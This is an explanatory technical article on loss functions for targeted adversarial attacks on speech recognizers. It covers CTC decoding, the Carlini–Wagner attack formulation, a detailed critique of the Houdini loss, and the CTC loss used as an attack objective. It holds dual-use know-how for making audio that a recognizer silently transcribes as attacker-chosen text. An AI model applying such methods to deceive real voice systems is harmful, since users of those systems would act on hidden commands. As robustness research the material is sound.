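# Loss functions for targeted attacks on speech recognizers that output text sequences

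## How a recognizer turns sound into text, and what an attacker's loss must do

A speech recognizer is a program that turns recorded speech into text. A targeted attack adds a small signal, called the perturbation, to a recording so that the recognizer outputs a sentence the attacker chose in advance, while a person still hears the original words. Carlini and Wagner's slides for *Audio Adversarial Examples* include an example with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recognizer. DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" and the perturbed clip as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

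The attacker finds the perturbation by gradient descent, which changes the signal in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces a number called the loss. The loss has to measure how far the recognizer is from outputting the chosen sentence. For a program that sorts images into a thousand classes, a suitable loss fits on one line. The right loss for a speech recognizer is much less obvious, because the recognizer outputs text of any length and its last stage is a search rather than a formula. Since 2017, researchers have tried four kinds of loss: a differentiable stand-in for the word error rate; the loss used to train many recognizers; a loss that acts on each slice of audio separately; and cross-entropy, for recognizers that write their text one token at a time.

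### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks a setup in which one second of sound is 16,000 samples, each a signed 16-bit integer. Most recognizers first cut this list into short slices, called frames, and compute how much energy each frame has in each of several dozen frequency bands. DeepSpeech works with 50 frames a second. OpenAI's recognizer, Whisper, takes a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). An attacker can differentiate through this preprocessing to work out how changing any single sample alters the network's input.

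The network then predicts characters from the frames. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) introduced a design that outputs one probability distribution per frame over the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and an extra symbol called the blank. The blank comes from *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006), which introduced a method, known as CTC, for training networks on recordings whose transcripts do not mark where each letter falls in the audio.

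There are usually far more frames than letters. At 50 frames a second, a word that lasts half a second covers 25 frames. An assignment of one symbol to every frame is an alignment, and CTC turns an alignment into text by a fixed rule: merge runs of the same symbol, then delete the blanks. With "–" for the blank, an alignment of ten frames collapses like this:

h h e – l l – l o o → h e – l – l o → hello

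If an l replaces the second blank, the four l's in a row merge into one and the text becomes "helo". *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) uses this example to show that the blank is needed, because without it no alignment could produce a double letter. Merging must also come before deleting the blanks. Deleting them first would bring all the l's together, and merging would then leave only one.

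CTC treats the labels at different frames as independent given the audio, so the probability of an alignment is the product of its per-frame probabilities. Many alignments collapse to the same text, and the probability of that text is the sum of their probabilities.

Choosing one text from these distributions is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at every frame and collapses the result. It is fast but can miss the most probable text. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter a has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, an alignment with probability 0.36, and outputs nothing. But the text "a" has probability 0.64, because three alignments collapse to it: a then a (0.16), a then blank (0.24), and blank then a (0.24).

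Graves and colleagues knew of no general, tractable way to find the most probable text, and practical systems approximate it, usually with beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidate openings of the text, extends each with every possible symbol, combines the scores of alignments that lead to the same opening, and discards all but the best. A wider beam, which keeps more candidates, takes more computation but is less likely to miss the most probable text.

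Beam search also lets a second model into the decision. Hannun and colleagues combined their network with a language model, a table of how probable word sequences are in written English, and searched for the text $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta \cdot \text{(number of words in } c).$$

Here $x$ is the audio, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the language model and the text's length. On its own, their network transcribed one clip as "what is the weather like in bostin right now", and the language model corrected the city to "boston". An attack may fail for the same reason, even when the perturbation makes the target the network's most probable text, because the language model shifts the search toward more ordinary text.

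Another family of recognizers, which includes Whisper, does without the blank and the collapse rule. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, built one network that compresses the audio into a sequence of vectors and a second, the attention decoder, that writes the text one character at a time. At each step the decoder computes a set of weights over the audio vectors (the "attention"), blends the vectors accordingly, and outputs a distribution over the next character given the audio and everything written so far. It stops when it outputs an end-of-sentence token. The probability of a text $y$ is then a product of conditional probabilities:

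$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Conditioning on earlier characters lets the model represent dependence between characters, which CTC's independent frames cannot express. For someone saying "triple a", the system of Chan and colleagues ranked both "triple a" and "aaa" among its top candidates. Once the text begins with "a", another "a" should be likely and an "r" should not. Conditioning also means that one wrong early character alters every later distribution, though training mostly avoids this by supplying the correct earlier characters. Greedy decoding and beam search both still work, with decoder steps in place of frames. Chan and colleagues kept 32 candidates in their beam search, and Olivier and Raj (2022) kept 5 when attacking Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

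### What counts as success, and how loud the attack is

The standard score for a recognizer is the word error rate (WER), which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns the output into the reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If a recognizer outputs "bostin" for "boston" in a nine-word sentence, that is one substitution and a WER of 11%. Jurafsky and Martin give WERs for good systems of about 1.4% on cleanly read audiobooks and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count. Olivier and Raj raised one small Whisper model's WER to 115%, while *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) caps WER at 100%.

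WER suits untargeted attacks, which only have to make the transcript wrong. These attacks are much easier than targeted ones but often gain the attacker little. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recognizer that outputs "test sentense" for "test sentence". A targeted attack has to produce one particular text. Carlini and Wagner, like Olivier and Raj, count it as a success only if the output matches the target exactly, so an output that is one letter off fails even if its WER against the target is low.

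The attacks are white-box, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as the attacker having complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. Without the parameters, the attacker can't compute the gradient directly. Carlini and Wagner also assume that the altered file goes straight into the recognizer, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between.

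Success alone proves little, since an attacker could simply replace the recording with someone reading the target aloud. The perturbation has to be small, and the literature has two main ways of saying how small. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks. Write $x$ for the recording, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x_i$ for a single sample. Then

$$\text{dB}(x) = \max_i \, 20 \log_{10} |x_i|, \qquad \text{dB}_x(\delta) = \text{dB}(\delta) - \text{dB}(x).$$

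(Their printed formula omits the absolute value, which is necessary because samples can be negative.) The result is negative whenever the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. They compare a gap of 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

Olivier and Raj use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares total energy:

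$$\text{SNR}(\delta, x) = 20\,(\log_{10} \|x\|_2 - \log_{10} \|\delta\|_2),$$

where $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Here higher is quieter. It is tempting to treat the two measures as the same number with the sign flipped, and they are not. Take a one-second recording with a peak of 20,000 and a root-mean-square level of 2,000. A faint hiss that shifts every sample by 200 in one direction or the other has a distortion of −40 dB and an SNR of only 20 dB. A click that shifts a single sample by 200 also has a distortion of −40 dB, but its SNR is 62 dB. So a figure of −38 dB in one paper and one of 38 dB in another do not describe equally quiet attacks. Neither formula models human hearing, either. Carlini and Wagner concede that theirs may not be a perfect measure and encourage readers to listen to the recordings.

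### The attack as an optimization problem

With a measure of size in hand, the attack has a compact statement. Let $C$ be the whole recognizer, decoding included, and $t$ the target text. The attacker wants to

$$\text{minimize } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \text{ and } x + \delta \in [-M, M],$$

where $M = 2^{15}$ is the largest value a sample can take. Clipping takes care of the range. The constraint on the text is the real obstacle. Change one sample slightly and the transcript almost always stays exactly as it was, until at some point a letter flips. Between flips there is no slope to follow. WER has the same defect, since it counts whole words.

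The way around this is to replace the constraint with a loss $\ell$ that varies smoothly, or nearly so, and that satisfies

$$\ell(x+\delta, t) \le 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad C(x+\delta) = t.$$

The attacker then minimizes a single sum, the penalized form of the problem:

$$\text{minimize } \text{dB}_x(\delta) + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t).$$

The loss should be zero exactly when the recognizer outputs the target transcript. If it could reach zero while the transcript was still wrong, gradient descent could settle on a failed attack. A loss that stayed positive after the transcript was right would be a less serious problem. The attack would still work, but gradient descent would keep adding to the perturbation and make it louder than necessary.

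The constant $c$ sets how heavily the loss weighs being transcribed as the target against keeping the change to the audio quiet. Carlini and Wagner studied this constant on images of handwritten digits in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference publication). The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below about 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but it changed the image more, because the first steps of descent then reduce the loss as fast as possible regardless of the size of the change. They therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of descent in each.

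Audio needed one more adjustment. A penalty on the peak makes the descent oscillate around a solution without settling, plausibly because the peak depends on one sample at a time, and when that one shrinks another takes its place. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalized the energy and turned the peak into a cap:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

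They start with a large $\tau$, lower it each time the attack succeeds, and stop when they can no longer find a solution. Olivier and Raj use a similar method on Whisper, multiplying the cap by 0.7 each time the model outputs the target, up to eight times.

### Why an image classifier makes this easy

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and computes one score, called a logit, for each. It outputs the label with the highest score. Write $Z_i(x')$ for the logit of label $i$ on the altered image $x'$. Of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared in their image paper, the one they found most effective is a hinge loss:

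$$\ell(x', t) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

The loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the target $t$, or zero if no other class scores higher. Ignoring ties, it is zero exactly when the classifier outputs $t$, so both guarantees hold.

The obvious alternative is cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. Suppose a classifier has the labels cat, dog and bird, and an attacker wants it to label an image of a cat as "bird". The last two columns of the table give the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the bird logit, which measures how hard the loss pushes that logit up.

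| State of the attack | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy | Push from hinge | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 4.14 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Bird narrowly ahead | 3, 2, 3.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bird far ahead | 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

At the start the two losses behave almost alike. They differ in the second row, where the attack has already succeeded. The hinge loss is flat there, so only the perturbation's size still contributes a slope to the penalized sum, and the descent shrinks the perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the benefit of the margin loss, its term for the hinge. If the perturbation shrinks so far that "cat" becomes the top label again, the hinge loss regains its slope and the descent hovers around the boundary. Cross-entropy still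 has a slope after the label has changed, because the target's probability can always be a little closer to 1. That slope is nearly half as steep as it was at the start, and it shrinks without ever reaching zero.

No fixed value of cross-entropy separates successful attacks from failed ones. Suppose an image classifier has three labels and the attacker's target is "bird". The attack succeeds if "bird" has a probability of 0.34 and the other labels have 0.33 each, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.08. It fails if "bird" has 0.49 and "cat" has 0.51, even though the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.71. A target probability above one half guarantees success, but many attacks succeed with a lower one.

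Cross-entropy did better in Carlini and Wagner's measurements than their summary suggests. They report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst of their seven losses and call cross-entropy the worst. But on handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, using their preferred way of keeping pixel values in range, the average change to the image (in the $L_2$ norm) was 3.47 with the hinge loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy, about a quarter more, and both succeeded every time. Three losses that use the softmax probabilities directly, without taking a logarithm, did much worse, succeeding on only 44% to 55% of images in the same test. A probability close to zero hardly changes when the image changes, so $c$ has to be huge for the descent to start (for one of these losses it averaged a million). Once the probability begins to rise, such a large constant makes the size term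 negligible.

The final version of the attack replaces the 0 in the hinge with $-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a margin the attacker sets. With $\kappa = 2$, the optimization would continue past the second row of the table until the bird logit exceeded the next highest logit by 2. An attacker might accept the larger perturbation to get a label that is harder to change. Carlini and Wagner mostly set $\kappa$ to zero, which gives the smallest perturbation.

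### No single score for a sentence

To use the same hinge on a recognizer, the attacker would replace labels with sentences and subtract the target sentence's score from the best score among all the others. The attacker can't find that best score by checking every sentence, because 26 letters and a space already make about 200 trillion strings of ten characters, and the network does not output a score for any of them.

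A CTC network outputs about 1,400 numbers per second of audio, each a score for one symbol in one frame. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments, and by Hannun's count a 50-character text has about $10^{40}$ alignments over 100 frames. An attention decoder can score any sentence the attacker feeds it, character by character, but finding the highest-scoring alternative requires a search through the other sentences.

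A recognizer does not necessarily output the highest-scoring text, so even a complete table of scores would not determine its output. It outputs the text that greedy decoding or beam search finds, sometimes with a language model's scores included. Carlini and Wagner point out that on images the network's output for a label is directly the probability of that label, whereas in audio a separate decoding step turns the network's outputs into text. A loss computed from the network's outputs does not include that step, but minimizing it still has to lead the decoder to output the attacker's target text.

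## Houdini, a substitute for word error rate, 2017

The earliest of these losses starts from the transcript that the search returns. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute for the word error rate of that transcript whose gradient an attacker can follow. They tested it on two kinds of image network and on a speech recognizer, and they describe the speech attack as the first to succeed against a deep recognizer. Houdini was much better at corrupting transcripts than at producing ones the attacker chose, and much of that weakness can be seen in the formula.

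### Why attack the error rate itself

A task loss is the measure people use to judge a system. A surrogate loss is a function with a usable gradient that replaces the task loss during optimization. For speech recognition, the task loss is the word error rate (WER), and the usual surrogate is the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a text. Cisse and colleagues objected that nobody had proved a link between the two losses. At best, an attacker could expect them to rise and fall together.

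Suppose a recognizer correctly transcribes a 20-word sentence. One perturbation makes the network almost certain of a single wrong letter, which lowers the probability of the true sentence to 0.001. Another makes a wrong letter more likely than the right one in each of five words, leaving each right letter with a probability of 0.25. The true sentence again has a probability of about 0.001, so the CTC loss is 6.9 in both cases. But the first perturbation causes a WER of 5% and the second a WER of 25%, so an attacker who wants as many wrong words as possible can't tell from the CTC loss which is better.

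The same concern applies to training. In *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015) trained a recognizer with an attention decoder to estimate edit distances instead of probabilities. Without a language model, it had a character error rate 13% lower (relative) than the same design trained with cross-entropy.

This worry matters less for targeted attacks. Once the target's probability passes one half, no other text can be more probable, so a low enough CTC loss guarantees that any decoder that finds the most probable text will output the target. The argument for attacking the WER applies mostly to untargeted attacks, which is where Houdini did well.

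The WER, however, does not give gradient descent a useful gradient. *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction* (McAllester, Hazan and Keshet, 2010) addresses the same problem in training, where the output jumps from one text to another as the weights change smoothly. The paper averages the error over a continuous population of recordings, so that a small change in the weights changes the output for a few of them. This average has a gradient, even though the error on almost every individual recording has a slope of zero. An attacker with only one recording cannot use this method because there is no population to average over.

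### Two ways to train on an error rate

*Houdini* builds on two earlier methods that its co-author Joseph Keshet helped develop. Both are for linear models, which give each candidate text $y$ a score $w \cdot \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of weights. The model outputs the text $\hat y_w$ with the highest score.

Direct loss minimization, the method of McAllester and colleagues, runs the search twice. The first search is the ordinary one. The second adds a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the task loss $L$ to every candidate's score, which tilts the search toward worse texts and returns some $y_{\text{direct}}$. Their theorem states that

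$$\nabla_w \, \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, \hat y_w)\big] = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{1}{\epsilon} \, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, y_{\text{direct}}) - \phi(x, \hat y_w)\big].$$

Training then moves the weights away from the features of the worse text. The task loss matters because it determines which text the second search finds. WER makes that search hard to do efficiently, because an efficient search needs a loss that it can add up piece by piece, and WER can't be split that way.

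The probit loss gets its smoothness from noise. Keshet, McAllester and Hazan (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Approach for Minimization of Phoneme Error Rate*, added a random Gaussian vector to the weights and took the average error of the resulting recognizers:

$$L_{\text{probit}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[L(y, \hat y_{w+\epsilon})\big], \qquad \nabla_w L_{\text{probit}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon \, L(y, \hat y_{w+\epsilon})\big].$$

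A small change in $w$ shifts the distribution of noisy weights, so the probability of each output changes smoothly. The gradient formula needs no derivative of the search. Training adds random noise to the weights and moves them away from noise that leads to many errors. On TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences, a linear recognizer trained this way had a phoneme error rate of 30.2%, against 33.4% for the same features under an older training rule. Training took a lot of computation because each update drew 1,000 noise vectors and ran the search twice for each vector.

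McAllester and Keshet (2011), in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*, proved that the probit loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited training data the noisy model it produces approaches the lowest task loss any linear model can reach on the same features. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, note that the probit loss is not convex, which makes it hard to guarantee that an optimizer will find the best weights.

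Houdini builds directly on the orbit loss from *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss* (Karmon and Keshet, 2015), which avoids most of the earlier computation by needing only one search per update. The orbit loss replaces the noisy weight samples with a single random number and compares only two outputs, the correct one and the predicted one. Houdini keeps that formula but uses a neural network's scores in place of the linear ones and changes the audio instead of the weights.

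### The formula and its gradient

Let $x'$ be the perturbed recording, $t$ the attacker's target, $\hat y$ the text that the recognizer currently outputs, and $g(x', y)$ the score that the network gives to a text $y$. Houdini is

$$H(x', t) = \mathbb{P}_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\gamma > g(x', t) - g(x', \hat y)\big] \cdot L(\hat y, t).$$

The first factor is the probability that a standard normal variable $\gamma$ exceeds the gap between the target's score and the predicted text's score. The second factor is the task loss, which for speech is the WER of the output against the target. A targeted attacker minimizes the product of these factors. An untargeted attacker replaces $t$ with the true transcript and maximizes the product.

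A probability is at most 1, so Houdini is never larger than the task loss. Cisse and colleagues stress this bound and also that Houdini approaches the task loss as the predicted text's lead in score grows. If $\hat y$ has the highest score of all texts, the gap is zero or negative, and a standard normal variable exceeds it at least half the time. Houdini then lies between half the WER and the full WER. An untargeted attacker who raises Houdini to 0.4 has caused a WER of at least 40%, and a targeted attacker who lowers it to 0.1 has a WER against the target of at most 20%. Both statements assume that the decoder returns the highest-scoring text, which CTC decoders do not always do.

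To find the gradient, write $\Delta$ for the gap $g(x',t) - g(x',\hat y)$. The first factor is an integral with $\Delta$ as its lower limit:

$$\mathbb{P}[\gamma > \Delta] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{\Delta}^{\infty} e^{-v^2/2} \, dv, \qquad \frac{d}{d\Delta}\,\mathbb{P}[\gamma > \Delta] = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/2}.$$

As long as the transcript stays the same, $L(\hat y, t)$ is a constant. The chain rule then gives

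$$\nabla_{x'} H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/2} \, L(\hat y, t) \, \big[\nabla_{x'}\, g(x', \hat y) - \nabla_{x'}\, g(x', t)\big].$$

A step against this gradient raises the target's score and lowers the score of the current transcript. No other text appears in the formula.

The scores come from the forward-backward algorithm, which CTC training already uses. It sums the probabilities of a text's alignments without listing them. The algorithm goes through the frames in order and keeps, for each position in the text, the total probability of all partial alignments that have reached that position, so it computes beginnings shared by several alignments only once. A second pass, from the last frame to the first, computes the other values needed for the derivatives. The attack runs the algorithm once for the target and once for the competing text.

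Suppose the recognizer outputs "call mom now" and the attacker wants "call tom now". One of the three words is wrong, so the WER against the target is 0.333. The last column gives the size of Houdini's gradient with respect to the score of either text.

| Target's score trails by | First factor | Houdini | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.08 |
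| 3 | 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.0015 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

Once the target's score is about 4 below the output's, Houdini agrees with the WER to three decimal places and is almost as flat. The closeness to the task loss that makes Houdini attractive in theory therefore also leaves it with almost no slope there. Just before the target's score reaches the output's, Houdini is still 0.167, and it drops straight to zero when the target becomes the output. Houdini is thus zero exactly when the attack has succeeded, as an attack loss is required to be, but this comes from the WER factor, which has no gradient.

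### What the word error rate contributes

*Houdini* presents the loss as tailored to the task's performance measure. In the gradient formula, however, the WER for one recording at one step is a single positive number that multiplies the whole gradient, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Cisse and colleagues do not draw this consequence.

One of the listed update rules is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, depending only on the sign of the gradient there. Another rule divides the gradient by its own length. Both discard any factor that multiplies the whole gradient, so an attacker could replace the WER with the character error rate, or with the number 1, and take the same next step. In the penalized form of the attack, which balances the loss against the size of the perturbation, the WER would act like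 a change in the constant $c$. The WER could influence the direction of the step if an attacker wanted one perturbation that works on many recordings, because it would weight some recordings more than others.

The measure can also affect the loss through the choice of the competing output. In their experiment on body joints, Cisse and colleagues compared the correct position of a joint with the highest-scoring position outside the radius that the measure tolerates. In 100 steps, this loss reduced the share of correctly placed joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while the loss used to train the network reduced it only to 24.12%. Direct loss minimization also uses the task loss to choose the competing output.

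The untargeted speech attacks set $\hat y$ to "Forty Two" on every clip, in place of the recognizer's real output. Some substitute is necessary because when the recognizer transcribes a clip correctly, the WER is zero and Houdini has no gradient. But the WER of "forty two" is 100% against any sentence of two or more words that contains neither "forty" nor "two", so the factor meant to tailor the attack to the WER had the same value for nearly every clip.

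### A distant target gets almost no pull

How strongly the Houdini loss pulls toward a target depends on the score $g$, which *Houdini* (2017) does not clearly define. A NIPS reviewer asked what "score" meant and called the notation confusing and contradictory in places, but the published version still refers only to the score that the network outputs. For a CTC recognizer, the natural candidates are the probability of a text and its logarithm. Both work badly for a distant target, for different reasons.

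Suppose the recognizer assigns its transcript a probability of 0.9, and each letter in which the target differs makes the target 1,000 times less probable. With log-probabilities, one different letter gives a gap of 6.9, and the factor $e^{-\Delta^2/2}$ is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Two letters give a gap of 13.8 and a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁴². Three letters give a gap of 20.7, and the factor rounds to zero in single precision, the usual format for neural networks. The smallest positive number in that format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this happens once the gap passes about 14. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and so is its sign. An attacker who noticed this could leave the factor out, since a sign or normalized step ignores its size.

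With probabilities the exponential is harmless. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the factor stays between 0.61 and 1. The trouble is in the scores' own gradients, because

$$\nabla_{x'}\, P(t \mid x') = P(t \mid x') \, \nabla_{x'} \log P(t \mid x').$$

The target's part of the gradient is proportional to the target's probability. If the two log-probabilities are about equally sensitive to the audio, the part that raises the target's probability in the example is 1,000 times weaker than the part that lowers the current transcript's when one letter differs, and a billion times weaker when three do. A sign step does not fix this, because it removes only the factor common to both parts, so the attack is still in effect untargeted. Carlini and Wagner's probability-based losses had the same weakness on images.

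The wording of *Houdini* suggests that the scores are probabilities. Cisse and colleagues describe a text's score as a sum over alignments, which is how its probability is computed, and they expect the gap to be small enough for the exponential to be close to 1. In their review, Wiyatno and colleagues also interpret the scores as probabilities, describing Houdini as a combination of the network's "smooth probability map" and the WER. However, the proof that Houdini approaches the task loss allows a score to grow without bound. Probabilities cannot, so using them keeps the first factor from exceeding 0.84. CTC software also usually returns logarithms.

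The orbit loss was less exposed to this problem. Karmon and Keshet divided the difference between the two outputs' features by its length and used a penalty to keep the weights small, so the gap between the outputs' scores stayed on roughly the same scale as the random number it was compared with. Houdini's formula does not set the scale of a neural network's scores. The consistency theorems also do not apply to attacks, because they concern linear models trained on unlimited data, while an attack changes one input to a fixed network.

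### Raising the word error rate

The recognizer in the speech experiments resembled DeepSpeech 2, a successor of Deep Speech, and had two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and one fully connected layer. Cisse and colleagues trained it with the CTC loss and used no language model. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, its WER was 12% and its character error rate (CER) was 1.5%. They attacked all 2,620 clips of the clean test set, once with the CTC loss and once with Houdini, at four perturbation sizes $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any single input value.

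| $\epsilon$ | WER, CTC loss | WER, Houdini | CER, CTC loss | CER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Houdini raised the WER more than the CTC loss did at every perturbation size, and its advantage was greatest for small perturbations. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the WER was 2.3 times as high with Houdini as with the CTC loss. After subtracting the recognizer's 12% WER on unperturbed audio, the increase was more than four times as large. In one example, the recognizer transcribed the original clip as "a great saint saint francis zaviour", with only the name Xavier wrong, and the perturbed clip as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir".

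The two error rates are hard to reconcile. A wrong character makes one word wrong, or two if it adds or removes a space. English text has about five and a half characters per word, counting the space, so a CER of 4.5% means roughly one wrong character in every four words. That produces a WER of 46.5% only if nearly all the errors add or remove spaces. Cisse and colleagues probably computed one of the rates in an unusual way. The ranking of the two losses is the same in both columns, but the absolute figures may be unreliable.

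It is also unclear what gave Houdini its lead. The WER factor can't explain it, because it was the same for almost every clip. If the scores were probabilities, "forty two" would have been so improbable that only the push away from the true transcript remained. With sign steps, that push has the same direction as an attack that raises the CTC loss of the true transcript, so the two should have done equal damage. If the scores were log-probabilities and the exponential was kept, the gap to "forty two" would usually have been far above 14 and the gradient zero. Either Cisse and colleagues ran a version of Houdini that differed from both, or their CTC attack did something other than push away from the true transcript. A version that uses log-probabilities and drops or rescales the exponential would fit the results. It follows the difference between two CTC gradients, which pushes toward "forty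 two" and away from the true transcript. That may well be a better untargeted attack than either push alone, but it has little to do with the word error rate.

Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test to find out whether people could hear the perturbation. A listener hears the original and perturbed clips in some order, then one of them again, and has to say which it was. About 100 people took part, with at least nine answers for each of 100 clips. The result was 53.73%, presumably the share of correct answers, since it can't be a share of 100 clips. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for 900 answers, so the result is a little over two standard errors above chance. The difference is tiny in practical terms, but their claim that it is statistically insignificant is doubtful if the answers were independent.

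The listening test most likely covers only the quietest setting. Cisse and colleagues repeat the 53.73% figure when they compare Houdini with the probit loss at $\epsilon = 0.05$, and they report no listening test for the larger perturbations that produced WERs of 66% to 96%. The probit loss, which used 20 noisy copies of the network, did slightly more damage than Houdini (a CER of 5.97% against 4.50%) but took 20 times the computation. Listeners picked out every probit clip, because the noise in the weights produced something like white noise in the audio.

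These perturbations are also hard to place on the decibel scales that later attacks use. The network takes spectrograms as input, and a NIPS reviewer who listened to the clips heard a buzzing and suspected that it came from the routine that turns spectrograms back into sound. This suggests the attack changed the spectrogram, not the waveform. If so, $\epsilon = 0.05$ does not translate into a peak level or an SNR.

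Some of the altered clips also caused errors in a recognizer that the attackers could not inspect. They played clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, which transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". It had transcribed the original recording almost correctly. *Houdini* shows two such cases but does not report how often this happened.

### Aiming at a chosen sentence

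For the targeted trials, Cisse and colleagues repeated the attack, starting each round from the previous round's perturbed clip. When the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript became wrong but did not resemble the target. When the two sounded alike, the transcript moved closer to the target but did not match it. In their example, which again uses the clip about Francis Xavier, the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the final transcript was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

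That output needs three word edits to become the five-word target, a WER of 60%. The only other example in the paper has a WER of 125% against its target. Neither would count as a success for Carlini and Wagner, who required an exact match. *Houdini* reports no success rate, perturbation size or number of rounds for targeted speech attacks, so the only evidence is these two transcripts and a sentence or two of description.

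One would expect this pattern from the formula if the scores are probabilities. A target that sounds like the original has some probability from the start, so the loss pulls the output toward it somewhat. For a target that sounds very different, the loss only pushes the output away from the current transcript. But Cisse and colleagues report no targeted trial with the CTC loss on the same recognizer, so their trials cannot show whether the loss was weak or the problem was hard. They attributed the pattern to the difficulty of the problem and concluded that targeted attacks are much more challenging on speech than on images. They had used the same loss to make a street-scene network label the pixels of a photograph in the shape of a minion, the cartoon character.

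## The CTC loss as an attack objective, 2018

Within a year of *Houdini*, Carlini and Wagner tried the CTC loss for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. They replaced the true transcript in the recognizer's training loss with the attacker's sentence, then used gradient descent to change the recording while keeping the network's weights fixed. DeepSpeech output every target exactly, including sentences unrelated to what the speaker said. In the slides for their talk, Carlini and Wagner call the CTC loss "the only necessary change" to the method they had used on images.

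### Adding up the alignments

Write $p_i(k)$ for the probability that the network gives to symbol $k$ at frame $i$, and $N$ for the number of frames. The probability of the target $t$ is the sum over all alignments $\pi$ that collapse to it, and the CTC loss is minus the logarithm of that sum:

$$P(t \mid x') = \sum_{\pi \to t} \; \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\pi_i), \qquad \ell(x', t) = -\ln P(t \mid x').$$

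The forward recursion, the first pass of the forward-backward algorithm, computes this sum. First write the target with a blank before it, after it and between all its characters, which turns $U$ characters into $2U+1$ symbols. Call this longer string $\tilde t$, and let $F_i(j)$ be the total probability of all ways to get through the first $i$ frames and end at position $j$ of $\tilde t$. Then

$$F_i(j) = p_i(\tilde t_j)\,\big[F_{i-1}(j) + F_{i-1}(j-1) + F_{i-1}(j-2)\big],$$

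where the last term counts only if $\tilde t_j$ is a character that differs from $\tilde t_{j-2}$. The three terms stand for staying on the same symbol, moving on by one, and skipping a blank. Hannun gives the reasons for the restriction. If $\tilde t_j$ is itself a blank, the skip would jump over a character of the target, and if the two characters are the same, the blank between them has to stay or they would merge.

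An alignment may start on the first blank or the first character and end on the last character or the last blank, so the target's probability is $F_N(2U) + F_N(2U+1)$. For a target of 50 characters and 100 frames, the recursion computes 10,100 values, each from at most three earlier ones.

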